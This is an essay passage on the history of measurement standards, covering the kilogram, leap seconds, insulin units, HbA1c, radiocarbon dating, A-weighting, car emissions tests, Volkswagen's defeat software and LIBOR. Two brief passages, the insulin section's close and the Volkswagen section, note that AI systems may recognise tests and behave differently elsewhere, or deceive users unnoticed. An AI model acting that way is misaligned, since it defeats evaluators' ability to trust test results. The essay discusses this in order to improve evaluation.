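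Stigler, a historian of statistics, adds a less innocent reason. He found that even the best of chemists' early reports on molecular weights gave figures only for the few runs that produced the favoured answer. He also thinks people who set standards have felt that admitting uncertainty would weaken their authority. Adrien-Marie Legendre, who devised a new statistical method while working on the metre survey, did not estimate how accurate the result was. Stigler jokes that Napoleon would not have welcomed two bars marking the range in which the true metre lay.

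The Earth–Sun distance was unusually hard to measure, and Youden presumably chose it because it made his point well. According to Stigler, successive values of the speed of light, Youden's other example, were not much better. Routine calibration is more reliable, because a weights inspector works far from the limits of what anyone can measure. The evidence applies mainly to new and difficult measurements, where nobody yet knows which faults to look for.

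### The drifting kilogram

The international kilogram had a mass of exactly one kilogram by definition, so no comparison could show it to be wrong. When BIPM took it out of its vault around 1990 and compared it with copies of similar age, most of the copies had gained mass relative to it, typically about 50 µg in a century. Either the copies had grown heavier or the prototype had become lighter. The cylinders were all made of the same alloy, so they might also have drifted together, which weighing them against each other would never reveal. The British Association had guarded against this in the 1860s by using different metals for its coils.

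In 2014 BIPM compared its everyday working standards with the prototype for the first time in more than twenty years and found that the unit it had been passing on to national laboratories was off by 35 µg.

Physicists disliked a unit that depended on one object's surface chemistry, and several other units, including the ampere, depended on the kilogram. To replace the cylinder with the Planck constant, they first had to measure the constant in terms of the cylinder. The early results illustrated Youden's point. A 2007 result from NIST's Kibble balance and a 2011 result from the silicon-sphere method differed by the equivalent of nearly 180 µg in a kilogram, although each had a stated uncertainty below 40 µg.

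Metrologists therefore required agreement between at least three independent experiments, including both methods, before making the change. None could have an uncertainty above 50 µg per kilogram, and at least one had to reach 20 µg per kilogram. Laboratories spent several years rebuilding equipment and tracing errors before most of the results agreed closely enough. In November 2018 the General Conference voted to fix the Planck constant at 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds, a value chosen to keep the kilogram the same size. The new definition took effect on 20 May 2019, the anniversary of the Metre Convention.

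The Conference also defined the ampere in terms of the charge of the electron. Since 1990 electrical laboratories had been using agreed values for two quantum effects to set the volt and the ohm, because these were more reproducible than the official definitions. The redefinition made the laboratory and official units agree again, which changed the volt by about one part in ten million.

### Atomic time and the leap second

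The Earth proved to be a worse clock than the ones people had built, and in 1967 the General Conference defined the second by the frequency of radiation from caesium atoms. BIPM calculates world time, known as *Coordinated Universal Time* (UTC), by averaging clocks in many countries, about 80 according to Alabama Public Radio (2022).

The atomic second matches 1/86,400 of a nineteenth-century day, and the Earth has slowed slightly since. If days last two milliseconds longer than 86,400 atomic seconds, atomic clocks get a full second ahead of the Earth's rotation in 500 days. Since 1972 timekeepers have kept UTC within 0.9 seconds of time measured by the Earth's rotation by occasionally adding a *leap second*. They have added 27, most recently at the end of 2016.

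Many computer systems assume that every minute has 60 seconds, so a leap second can make them fail. Dickinson (2026), in *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'*, mentions failures at LinkedIn, Reddit and the airline Qantas during the leap second of 2012. The International Telecommunication Union, which set the leap-second rule, put off a decision on changing it several times, according to UTS's *It’s time-out for leap seconds*. Russia, whose navigation satellites incorporate leap seconds, opposed the change. In 2022 the General Conference nonetheless asked for a plan to raise the 0.9-second limit by 2035, to a value that would keep UTC continuous for at least a century.

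Then the Earth's rotation sped up a little. If that continued, timekeepers would have to remove a second for the first time, and nobody knew how software would handle it. By March 2026, according to the BIPM minutes, most member states' representatives wanted the change made as fast as possible because of this risk. On 15 October 2026 the Conference voted to raise the limit from 0.9 seconds to one hour from 20 May 2027, eight years earlier than planned.

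The Conference has therefore loosened the link between clocks and the Earth's rotation without formally ending it. If the day starts at exactly 86,400 seconds and lengthens by 2.3 milliseconds per century, the rate Dickinson gives, the gap would be about 42 seconds after a hundred years and would take more than nine centuries to reach an hour. In most places, time zones and summer time already put clock noon far more than 42 seconds away from solar noon.

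Some users need to know the Earth's exact position, including astronomers who predict the path of an eclipse. They will have to apply a published correction that grows over time. Certain radio stations broadcast the correction in a code that cannot represent a figure above 0.9 seconds, and according to the BIPM minutes, they have until 2040 to change it. A later generation may have to insert an hour without any practice, unless governments find it easier to shift their time zones.

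## Quantities that only a test defines: insulin and blood tests, 1920s to 2010s

On 23 January 1922 doctors at Toronto General Hospital gave Leonard Thompson, a fourteen-year-old with diabetes, an injection of five cubic centimetres of ox pancreas extract. The extract contained insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and with daily injections Thompson recovered his strength. Any good laboratory could have checked the volume against a national standard, but nobody could say how much insulin the extract contained.

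Chemists had not yet isolated insulin, so they could not weigh it separately from the impurities in the extract. They could measure the extract's strength only by its effect on a living body, which made that strength a procedure-defined quantity. According to *Metrology part 1*, the reference for such a quantity can be a material sample or a procedure. A bottle of insulin could still be traced through a chain of calibrations, but in the 1920s the chain had to end at a written test or a jar of powder.

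### The rabbit unit

James Collip, a biochemist on the Toronto team, found that insulin gave healthy rabbits low blood sugar and convulsions. The team wanted a more dependable *assay*, or test of strength, but wrote in *Effect of Insulin on Normal Rabbits* that for the time being they had to "fall back on" the rabbit test. The original unit was the amount of insulin that lowered the blood sugar of a two-kilogram rabbit to 0.045% within four hours and caused symptoms, as quoted in *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)* (de Leiva-Hidalgo and de Leiva-Pérez, 2022).

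This unit was too large for patients who needed only a fraction of it. In December 1922 the university's Insulin Committee, which managed the patent and tested manufacturers' batches, introduced a "clinical unit" one-fifth the size, and the following year it settled on one-third. *Naissance d'une biopolitique des médicaments* (Sinding, 2007) reports that the committee found Henry Clowes, research director at the American manufacturer Eli Lilly, had been dividing the original unit by four instead of five, so a Lilly unit was meant to be 25% stronger than a Toronto one. Clowes replied that insulin might deteriorate before use, and that doctors complained about weak insulin but not about strong insulin. The committee made Lilly change its unit. British producers then had to change theirs too, and the rebottling was expensive.

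Some rabbits convulsed sooner than others, so the committee tried to standardise them by specifying their weight, having them fast for 24 hours, and setting fixed times for taking blood. In *Error of Determination of Toxicity* (1927), the pharmacologist J. W. Trevan showed why this could not fully work. He reported that the percentage of mice that convulsed rose gradually with the dose of insulin. Animals differ in sensitivity, so there is no single dose at which mice convulse, and a unit based on one animal's reaction depends on which animal is used.

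Patients also helped check the strength of insulin. They weighed their food, tested their urine and injected themselves at home, and some wrote to Frederick Banting, one of insulin's discoverers, when a new batch seemed weaker or stronger than the last. Sinding argues that until at least the end of 1924 manufacturers could not have standardised insulin without reports from patients and clinics.

### Comparing each batch with a dry powder

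The British physiologist Henry Dale disagreed with Toronto's starting point. He wanted every laboratory to compare its insulin with a dry sample kept under vacuum, a principle he credited to the German scientist Paul Ehrlich. In the 1890s doctors had begun treating diphtheria with horse serum, which varied in strength from batch to batch. Ehrlich kept one serum as the standard and measured the strength of every other batch against it, according to *Applying the science of measurement to biology*. Weak serum was dangerous, and *International Biological Reference Preparations for Epidemic Infectious Diseases* mentions an early English product that did not work at all.

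A League of Nations committee took up Dale's proposal in Edinburgh in July 1923. Five manufacturers' laboratories contributed insulin, and the National Institute for Medical Research in London turned it into a stable powder. It tested at between 8.4 and 8.8 units per milligram. Toronto's Insulin Committee settled on 8 and recommended this to an international conference in Geneva in 1925. From then on, one unit was the activity of an eighth of a milligram of that powder. Dale compared the powder to a currency, because any country could test its insulin on whatever species and by whatever method it trusted, as long as it tested the powder the same way.

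Suppose rabbits in London react as if every dose were 25% larger than it is. A bottle that holds 100 units by Toronto's rabbits would seem to hold 125 in London, and a patient who injected 20 London units from it would receive only 16 Toronto units. If the London laboratory also tests the powder on its rabbits, the powder seems 25% stronger too, so the ratio between the bottle and the powder is correct. The rabbits' sensitivity cancels out, much as the strength of the Earth's magnetic field did in Maxwell's measurement of the ohm.

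Statisticians later designed the assay so that other sources of variation also cancelled. In the *twin cross-over* design, each rabbit receives the standard on one day and the new batch on another, with one of them at double the dose. Rüggeberg, Wanglin and colleagues (2023), in *Progress towards the Replacement of the Rabbit Blood Sugar Test*, used four groups of at least six rabbits and left two to six days between injections. The figures below are invented. The last column gives the fall in blood sugar after the double dose minus the fall after the single dose, in milligrams per 100 millilitres.

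| Group | First injection | Second injection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard, double dose | New batch, single dose | 40 − 23 = 17 |
| 2 | Standard, single dose | New batch, double dose | 43 − 20 = 23 |
| 3 | New batch, double dose | Standard, single dose | 43 − 20 = 23 |
| 4 | New batch, single dose | Standard, double dose | 40 − 23 = 17 |

The average difference, 20, is the effect of doubling the dose. At equal doses, the batch lowers blood sugar by 3 more than the standard does. Each doubling adds the same amount to the fall, so a difference of 3 corresponds to 3/20 of a doubling, and the batch is 2^(3/20), or about 1.11, times as strong as the standard. The manufacturer would have to dilute it by about a tenth. USP's *Insulin Assays*, the American pharmacopoeia's procedure, contains the same calculation in logarithms.

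The calculation uses only the difference between each rabbit's two responses, so an unusually sensitive rabbit has little effect on the result. A hot day also has little effect, because half the rabbits receive each preparation on each day. Chance changes in a rabbit between the two days remain, and only more rabbits can reduce their effect. In *A Comparison of Three Methods for the Assay of Commercial Insulin Preparations*, Romans, Reid and Young (1950) used 32 rabbits for each of 14 commercial insulins. The American procedure requires a 95% range of about ±10%, and halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many rabbits. This helps explain why Rüggeberg and colleagues' company, Sanofi, used many thousands of rabbits before 2018.

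### Replacing the powder without changing the unit

The League's powder could not last for ever, so its keepers had to transfer the unit to a new sample. The Connaught Laboratories in Toronto made fifty grams of insulin crystals for the second standard, and several laboratories tested them against the old powder. In *The Prolongation of Insulin Action*, Best recalls that he, Dale and the Danish physiologist August Krogh recommended a value of 22 units per milligram, which they believed would keep the unit's strength the same. The League accepted it in 1936. Later replacements worked the same way.

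| Reference material | Units per milligram | Weight of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Powder, 1925 | 8 | 0.125 mg |
| Crystals, 1936 | 22 | 0.045 mg |
| Beef and pork crystals, 1958 | 24 | 0.042 mg |
| Pure dry human insulin, current definition | 28.8 | 0.0347 mg |

The weight of a unit fell by more than two-thirds as manufacturers removed impurities, but patients could go on injecting the same number of units. But an error in any handover between standards would have passed into all the later ones, and chemists had no independent way of finding it until they had pure insulin to weigh. They could at least check whether a sample was decaying. Storring, Greaves and colleagues (1975), in *Stability of the 4th International Standard for Insulin*, found that ampoules kept in the dark for twelve years still had about 96% of their original activity (95% range 93% to 99%).

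Comparison also works less well when the sample and the standard are different substances. The 1958 standard was a mixture of beef and pork insulin, which act at slightly different speeds. When testers measured blood sugar at two and a half hours instead of thirty minutes, the estimated strength of pure human insulin against this standard fell by 18%, while that of beef insulin rose by 9%. Bristow, Gaines Das and Bangham therefore studied separate standards for human, beef and pork insulin in *World Health Organization International Standards* (1988).

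Laboratories can now weigh insulin. WHO's *Phase 1 study protocol* (2019) set out a plan to replace the human insulin standard, whose value came from animal tests, with one defined by mass. Since 2020 the American pharmacopoeia has also accepted a test on cultured cells that carry the human insulin receptor. When Rüggeberg and colleagues compared the cell test with the rabbit test on 19 batches, the cell results averaged 95% of the rabbit results, though individual batches ranged from 80% to 119%.

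### HbA1c before and after 1993

A blood test for diabetes was also hard to standardise. Glucose in the blood slowly attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red cells. One of the products, *HbA1c*, reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, and laboratories report it as a share of all haemoglobin. Glucose can attach at dozens of places on the molecule, and laboratory methods pick up different fractions because some separate the products by electric charge and others by structure. The reported share therefore depended on the machine a laboratory used.

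*Measurement of HbA1c in multicentre diabetes trials* explains that in 1993 the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial reported that patients' average HbA1c was a critical determinant of their long-term risk of damage to blood vessels. The trial made HbA1c much more useful, but only to doctors whose laboratories measured it as the trial had. In a talk published by QuidelOrtho, a diagnostics company, Dr Little of the American standardisation programme describes HbA1c testing that year as "chaos". Little's chart shows methods scattered widely around the target value in 1993 and grouped closely around it almost thirty years later.

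American clinical chemists set up a committee in 1993 to make results traceable to the trial, and its work led to the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP) in 1996. They used the trial's method as the reference without waiting for a chemically perfect one. The method also counted some substances that were not HbA1c, but it had produced the evidence about patients, and a doctor who saw a result of 7% needed to know what had happened to trial patients with 7%.

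To apply for a certificate, a laboratory or manufacturer measures 40 patients' blood samples, and a reference laboratory measures the same 40. For manufacturers, 36 of the 40 results must fall within 5% of the reference laboratory's. Until 2019 the rule was 37 within 6%, according to NGSP. Large "Level I" laboratories need 37 within 5% and must also measure ten fresh samples every quarter. They lose their place on the list after two failed or missing quarters in a row. The programme prefers fresh blood because some methods give different results with freeze-dried samples.

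NGSP's *Obtaining Certification* explains that a certificate lasts one year and covers only the equipment and reagents the applicant used. NGSP's *Certificate of Traceability* for Medpace Laboratories, dated 1 June 2026, therefore lists the instrument and the lot numbers of its column, calibrators and reagents. It also certifies that the results are traceable to the trial, which reported 33 years earlier. The reference laboratories compare their results with one another every month.

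A tolerance of 5% is fairly generous. If a patient's true value is 7.0%, one certified laboratory could report 6.65% and another 7.35%. Westgard's *Quality Requirements and Standards* notes that a change of 0.5 points is supposed to make a doctor reconsider the treatment, so a patient who only changed laboratories could seem to need new drugs. Westgard also reports a complaint that manufacturers could choose the reference method most like their own for the comparison.

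Laboratories nevertheless came to agree well on HbA1c. In the first EurA1c trial, 2,166 laboratories in 17 countries measured the same blood, and *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals* reports that bias was low overall, though some differences remained between countries and methods. *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes* reports a bias between laboratories of −3% to +2.5% for HbA1c and −6% to +7% for plasma glucose. Laboratories thus agreed better on HbA1c, which had needed a programme to make its results consistent, than on glucose, a simple, well-defined chemical.

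### A better method and a lower number

To establish what the test was measuring, the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) defined HbA1c in the mid-1990s as haemoglobin with glucose attached to the start of the protein's beta chain. In its reference method, an enzyme cuts off the first six amino acids of that chain. Technicians then separate the pieces that carry glucose from those that don't and measure both, as *Impact of haemoglobin variants on the use of haemoglobin A1c* describes.

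Because this method leaves out the other substances that older machines counted, it gives a lower number for the same blood. The IFCC reports results in millimoles per mole, or molecules with glucose per thousand. The two scales are related by an equation:

HbA1c (%) = 0.0915 × HbA1c (mmol/mol) + 2.15

A result of 53 mmol/mol converts to 7.0% on the old scale (0.0915 × 53 + 2.15). But 53 mmol/mol is also 53 per thousand, or 5.3%. A doctor who mistook 5.3% for an old-scale result would think the patient healthy, since doctors diagnose diabetes at 6.5%. Reporting the result in mmol/mol makes that mistake less likely.

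With the equation, doctors could still use the trial's findings and compare a patient's new results with old ones. *Association between Glycosylated Hemoglobin and Serum Uric Acid* gives the version that American researchers used for national survey data from 2011 to 2020. Japan had its own calibration and also converted its results. In a long-running Japanese study, organisers sent the same samples to every health centre, fitted a line to correct each centre's results, and converted them all to the American scale.

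Converting a result from one scale to the other changes the relative size of its error. A 5% error at 7.0% is 0.35 points, which equals 3.8 mmol/mol, or about 7% of 53. The same laboratory therefore looks less precise in the newer unit, because the constant 2.15 makes the older percentages larger without adding to their errors. International agreements in 2007 and 2010 made the IFCC method the only recognised reference, but many countries kept the percentages. Keeping them does little harm as long as the two networks keep checking the equation against each other, which they do twice a year.

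Laboratories have not got that far with many blood tests. *From Method-Defined Signals to Reference Measurement Procedures* discusses ProGRP, a protein used as a marker for lung cancer. Antibody tests detect whichever parts of the protein their antibodies can bind to, while mass spectrometers usually count one fragment of it. Both methods can be accurate while measuring different quantities, so comparing their results won't reconcile them until people agree which quantity they want to measure.

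### What a behavioural test would need

Measurements of insulin and HbA1c became dependable through a stable reference sample, a required comparison between laboratories, and a link to what happened to patients. A reference sample looks feasible for testing how an AI system behaves, because a developer could preserve one version of a model and every tester could run it alongside the new one, as Dale's laboratories did with the powder. But the beef and pork standard suggests a limit. If a new model recognises tests more often than the preserved one, comparing the two will not cancel the resulting error. Comparison between laboratories needs money, access and a body that can insist on it, all of which the NGSP obtained.

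The link to outcomes would probably be hardest to establish. A programming test is easy enough to link to outcomes, because people soon find out whether a program works. With deception, somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to the behaviour the test measured. Doctors in the diabetes trial could examine each patient's eyes and kidneys, but a person deceived by an AI system may not know it. The link might not last, either, because while blood vessels respond to sugar much as they did in 1993, a new model could earn the same score as its predecessor for a different reason.

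## Measures known to be wrong that stayed in use, 1936 to 2023

The older HbA1c percentages are a mild case of lock-in. Everyone might gain if all laboratories changed scales at once, but a laboratory that changed alone would only confuse the doctors it serves. Other faulty measures have done more damage, mostly where someone could profit from the error.

### Radiocarbon ages and the old half-life

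Plants take in carbon-14, a weakly radioactive form of carbon, from the air, and animals get it by eating plants. After death the intake stops and the carbon-14 slowly decays, so the amount left indicates how long ago the organism died. The American chemist Willard Libby, who developed this dating method in the late 1940s, used a *half-life*, the time in which half of the carbon-14 decays, of 5,568 years. By 1962 three new measurements had given an average of 5,730 years, with an uncertainty of 40 years.

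Radiocarbon specialists who met in Cambridge that year nevertheless kept Libby's half-life. According to the journal Radiocarbon's *Editorial Statement* of 1963, this gave them time to study the half-life and other uncertainties before anyone republished all the existing dates. Readers could convert an age to the better half-life by multiplying it by 1.03.

The temporary decision became permanent. Stuiver and Polach (1977), in *Reporting of 14C Data*, made the old half-life part of the definition of a "conventional radiocarbon age" and told laboratories to leave its error out of their stated uncertainties. Hatté (2026), in *Proper reporting and archiving of ¹⁴C data*, gives laboratories the same formula:

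age = −(5568 / ln 2) × ln F

F is the sample's carbon-14 as a fraction of a fixed modern reference. If F is 0.5366, the formula gives an age of 5,000 years. A half-life of 5,730 years would give 5,145. Hatté puts the best current estimate of the half-life at about 5,700 years, which would give 5,118, so laboratories that had switched to 5,730 in 1962 would now have a reason to switch again.

At a radiocarbon age of 5,000 years, the wrong half-life causes an error of 145 years, which would matter to an archaeologist. The formula causes a larger error by assuming that the air has always held the same proportion of carbon-14. Scientists know this assumption is false from wood whose true age they can find by counting tree rings. A radiocarbon age of 5,000 years corresponds to a true age of roughly 5,700, so correcting the half-life alone would have removed only about a fifth of the error. Radiocarbon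 published a warning in 1977 that refinements which deal with some uncertainties and ignore others may mislead.

Laboratories now correct for both errors at once with a *calibration curve*, which lists the radiocarbon ages of tree rings and other samples of known age. Those ages are also calculated with a half-life of 5,568 years. A sample with an F of 0.5366 matches a tree ring with the same F whatever half-life is used, provided the sample and the curve share it. The error in the half-life therefore cancels, as the rabbits' sensitivity did when laboratories tested insulin against a common powder. If somebody corrected only the sample's age, to 5,145 years, before looking it up, the final date would be too old by perhaps a century or two.

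The old half-life therefore does little harm to specialists who know the rule, but other readers were more likely to be misled. In 1963, at users' request, the journal began printing BC dates. It calculated them by subtracting 1,950 from the radiocarbon age, because the "present" in these ages is fixed at AD 1950. Our sample with a radiocarbon age of 5,000 years would have appeared as 3050 BC, although it actually dated from about 3750 BC. The journal gave up the practice after a conference in 1976. Under the rules in Millard (2014), *Conventions for reporting radiocarbon determinations*, anyone who publishes a calibrated date must also name the curve and the software.

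### A decibel for quiet sounds

People hear low notes less well than high ones, especially when the notes are quiet. In 1933 the American researchers Harvey Fletcher and W. A. Munson published curves showing how strong tones of different pitch had to be to sound equally loud. In 1936 the first American standard for sound level meters used two of these curves to adjust the readings. Curve A came from quiet tones of about 40 decibels, and curve B from tones of about 70. A meter with only one setting had to use A.

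*A-weighting*, the adjustment based on the first curve, subtracts nothing from a tone at 1,000 hertz (Hz), which is in the range of a human voice. It subtracts about 19 decibels from a hum at 100 Hz and about 30 from a rumble at 50 Hz. The result is given in *dBA*.

In the 1950s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wanted one method of measuring noise that every country could use. *The Impact of A-weighting Sound Pressure Level Measurements* (St. Pierre and Maguire, 2004) quotes the acoustics researcher Eberhard Zwicker's account of the plan. The ISO would start with A-weighting, which was cheap and needed only existing technology, although its members knew the results could be misleading. It would then introduce a more accurate method based on perceived loudness. The ISO published two such methods a few years later, but few people adopted them.

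Regulators then wrote A-weighting, a stopgap, into law. When they began to limit workplace noise in the late 1960s, they knew that hearing was most vulnerable between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, the range that A-weighting emphasises. American employers must still keep a worker's eight-hour average exposure at or below 90 dBA, and the European Union's limit is 87 dBA.

Authorities also use dBA, less successfully, to decide whether a noise is too loud for the neighbours. St. Pierre and Maguire cite an experiment in which dBA readings understated loudness by as much as 14 decibels when most of the noise was below 400 Hz. This is a large error, because listeners usually judge a sound that is 10 decibels stronger to be about twice as loud. The mistake was to apply the 1933 curve for quiet tones to noise from lorries and compressors. The curve itself has held up well, and *A-weighting in detail*, an article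 by the audio test equipment maker Lindos, reports that it agrees with the ISO's much later revision.

A hypothetical compressor that gives off a hum of 80 decibels at 100 Hz and a whine of 70 decibels at 1,000 Hz would measure 70.5 dBA. Silencing the hum completely would lower the reading to 70, while making the whine 10 decibels quieter would lower it to 63.5. A manufacturer who had to meet a limit of 65 would reduce the whine and leave the neighbours with the hum, which also passes more easily through walls.

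St. Pierre and Maguire argue for replacing dBA and gather evidence that favours doing so. They accept that dBA is a good guide to the risk of hearing damage in most cases, though one study they cite found that it understated temporary hearing loss from low-frequency noise. Some European countries have added separate methods for such noise. In a 2001 comparison, the Danish method predicted annoyance best, but it works only for sounds with most of their energy below 250 Hz. Curve B matched listeners' judgments better than curve A in several experiments, but hardly anyone uses it. By 2004 an inexpensive meter could have calculated loudness properly, but manufacturers saw little demand for one.

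### Cars that did better in the laboratory

The European Union measures a new car's fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions on rollers in a laboratory, because results on the road vary from day to day. Until 2017 it used the New European Driving Cycle, a procedure that dated largely from the 1990s. Governments based car taxes on its results, and from 2009 the EU set CO₂ targets with penalties for manufacturers that missed them.

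*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared official fuel consumption figures with fuel records for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, collected from drivers, leasing companies, magazines and others. Cars used 8% more fuel than the official figure in 2001 and 39% more in 2017. An earlier report of the same name by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group (ICCT, 2017), put the gap at 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2016. Both show a rise of more than 30 percentage points. Drivers who log their fuel may be unusual, but that cannot explain the increase if they are unusual in the same way every year.

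For a car with the 2017 average of 5.1 litres per 100 kilometres, using 39% more fuel adds about 300 litres over 15,000 kilometres, which costs nearly €400 at €1.30 a litre. Tietge and colleagues also cite an estimate that eleven governments lost about €10 billion in vehicle tax in 2016. Official emissions fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, while the researchers' estimate of real emissions fell by about 10%.

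Manufacturers learned to get better results from the test, mostly by legal means. Laboratories set the resistance of the rollers using figures for how much the tyres and the air hold a car back on the road. Manufacturers supplied those figures, and independent testers got higher ones. One study attributes more than a third of the gap between test and road results to this difference, and another attributes more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory procedure. The test was also run with the air conditioning off. The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which is consistent with engineers designing for the test. A manufacturer that reported realistic figures had to spend more to meet the same target.

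The EU began replacing the test in 2017, and since 2021 new cars have had to carry a device that records their fuel use. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (2026) analysed the records of about 8 million cars. Petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids, emitted 18% more CO2 than the official figure in 2021 and 19% more in 2023. The new test is clearly better, though the gap is still growing slowly.

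Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on fuel, do far worse. Their official emissions figures assume a certain share of electric driving, and in 2023 their actual emissions were about five times those figures. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that the European Commission changed the formula in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, from T&E, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, gives a higher ratio for 2024.

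ICCT's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* reports that US regulators had long checked cars already in use, and that the fuel figures given to buyers there were close to what drivers achieved. Those checks did not prevent the best-known case of cheating, which involved nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, rather than fuel.

### Volkswagen's software and the road test

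In May 2014 engineers at West Virginia University reported on road tests of three diesel cars that they had run for the ICCT. They fitted each car with portable equipment that measured its exhaust and drove it along set routes (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). Two of the cars were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit.

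Volkswagen had installed software that switched a car's emission controls fully on when it detected an emissions test and made them less effective in normal driving. This let nitrogen oxide emissions rise to as much as 40 times the limit, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency formally accused the company on 18 September 2015. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that Volkswagen had by then admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million cars in the United States.

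Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed the software, however accurate the instruments, because the fault was present every time. Youden made the same point about physicists who repeated their measurements under constant conditions. The road test was less precise and harder to repeat, but Volkswagen had not prepared for it. It was also cheap; Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) list the project's award at about $69,387.

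After the scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find such software and would no longer rely only on the laboratory, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015). A more realistic laboratory test would have helped less, because a product that can detect when it is being tested, as some AI systems now can, may behave differently elsewhere.

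### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was meant to show the interest rate large banks paid to borrow from one another without security. Banks that made variable-rate loans could tie the interest to LIBOR, so that their income rose and fell with their own borrowing costs. The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, began publishing LIBOR in 1986. By 2012, contracts with a face value of about $300 trillion referred to it, including mortgages, company loans and above all derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on another price or rate.

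Each working day, a panel of banks reported the rates at which they thought they could borrow in various currencies and for various lengths of loan. The administrators discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the reports and averaged the rest. They asked for estimates because no bank borrowed in every currency for every period each day. Because the reports were estimates, nobody could easily show that one was wrong.

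Discarding the extremes is a weak safeguard against a dishonest bank. Suppose sixteen banks would honestly report 5.00%, 5.01% and so on up to 5.15%. The middle eight run from 5.04% to 5.11% and average 5.075%. If the bank at 5.04% instead reports 5.20%, the administrators discard its figure, but the bank at 5.12% moves into the middle group and the average rises to 5.085%. A trader at the dishonest bank who held three-month contracts on $10 billion that paid out when LIBOR rose would gain $250,000.

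Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted LIBOR reports to raise or lower them, and some arranged this with other banks. During the financial crisis of 2007–09, some banks also reported low rates because admitting to paying a high one would have made them look as if they were in trouble. Journalists and officials suspected this at the time, and in June 2008 the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent the Bank of England proposals for making LIBOR more credible. Barclays was the first bank to settle, in June 2012, for about £290 million, and fines on all the banks eventually came to roughly $9 billion.

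British prosecutors also won convictions against some traders, but the rules had been so loose that lawyers kept arguing about what counted as an honest report. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best known of the traders, because the trial judge had wrongly decided part of that question instead of leaving it to the jury.

An official British review in 2012 recommended repairing LIBOR instead of replacing it, because so many contracts depended on it. A new administrator took over in 2014 under a regulator's supervision, but there were still too few loans to base the rate on, since banks had largely stopped lending to one another without security. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, who then headed Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said that for one of the published rates the panel banks had made only fifteen suitable loans in 2016. The banks were reluctant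 to keep submitting estimates, and Bailey announced that the regulator would not make them do so after 2021.

American authorities had already chosen a successor, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). The New York Fed calculates it from actual overnight loans backed by government bonds, and these loans totaled around $1 trillion a day. A bank cannot easily move such a rate by submitting a false estimate. Unlike LIBOR, SOFR includes almost no allowance for the risk that a bank will fail, so it is normally lower. For derivatives, the industry added the median difference between the two rates over five years to SOFR. This was about 0.26 percentage points for three-month dollar contracts.

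Many older contracts had no provision for the end of LIBOR. Some would have frozen a variable rate at its last published value for years. The US Congress passed a law in 2022 that moved such contracts to SOFR. Most versions of LIBOR ended after December 2021, and the banks made their last dollar reports on 30 June 2023, fifteen years after the New York Fed's proposals. For contracts that still could not change, LIBOR's administrator published a version calculated by formula until September 2024.

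### Why some faults grew

| Measure | Can the measured party respond to it? | Is there an independent second measure? | What does switching cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiocarbon age | No | Yes, tree rings of known age | Revising decades of published ages, for almost no gain |
| A-weighted decibel | Partly, by treating only the noise that counts | Yes, loudness calculations, but few laws require them | Rewriting limits and losing comparison with old hearing studies |
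| Official car test | Yes, by designing cars for it | Yes, fuel records and road tests | Resetting taxes and targets |
| LIBOR | Yes, the banks supplied the figures | Hardly, because there were so few real loans | Amending contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars |

The first column probably matters most. The carbon-14 in a piece of charcoal does not change in response to measurement, so the error in the half-life has stayed at about 3% for more than sixty years. Car engineers could respond to the test, and the gap between test and road results more than quadrupled. LIBOR was the most exposed to manipulation because banks could change the number without changing anything real.

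An independent measure helps only if somebody acts on it. Researchers had better ways of measuring loudness for decades, but regulators seldom asked for them. The ICCT began documenting the fuel gap in 2012, but the old European test remained in force for another five years. The American road test had a faster effect because it pointed to a named company breaking the law, and a regulator could pursue the case.

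Which measures survived depended on more than cost. LIBOR was by far the most expensive of the four to replace, yet it is the only one that has disappeared completely. The scandal embarrassed regulators, and the banks wanted to stop supplying the figures. Adding a loudness limit to noise law would cost much less, but no comparable scandal has forced the change, and people who live beside a humming compressor have little influence over an international standard.

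### The case for keeping a faulty measure

People use most measurements to compare things, and a fault that affects everything equally leaves the comparison intact. Two samples with radiocarbon ages of 5,000 and 4,000 years are in the right order whichever half-life the laboratory uses. Replacing a measure also makes new readings hard to compare with old ones. A factory inspector who abandoned dBA could no longer judge a workshop against the studies that linked dBA readings to deafness, and those studies took decades of exposure to produce. The replacement will have faults too, and at first people will know less about them. The EU's new car test greatly reduced the gap between test and road results for petrol cars, but its figures for plug-in hybrids were very inaccurate.

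When the error is the same for everyone, it is usually better to keep the measure and publish a correction, as metrologists did when they lowered values derived from the old kilogram by 12 micrograms. A single correction fails when the error depends on what is being measured. Suppose one car officially emits 100 grams of CO₂ per kilometre but really emits 145, and another officially emits 110 but really emits 125. A tax based on the official figures would be lower for the dirtier car, and multiplying both figures by 1.4 would not change that. Regulators need a separate reading for each car, which the on-board devices can now supply.

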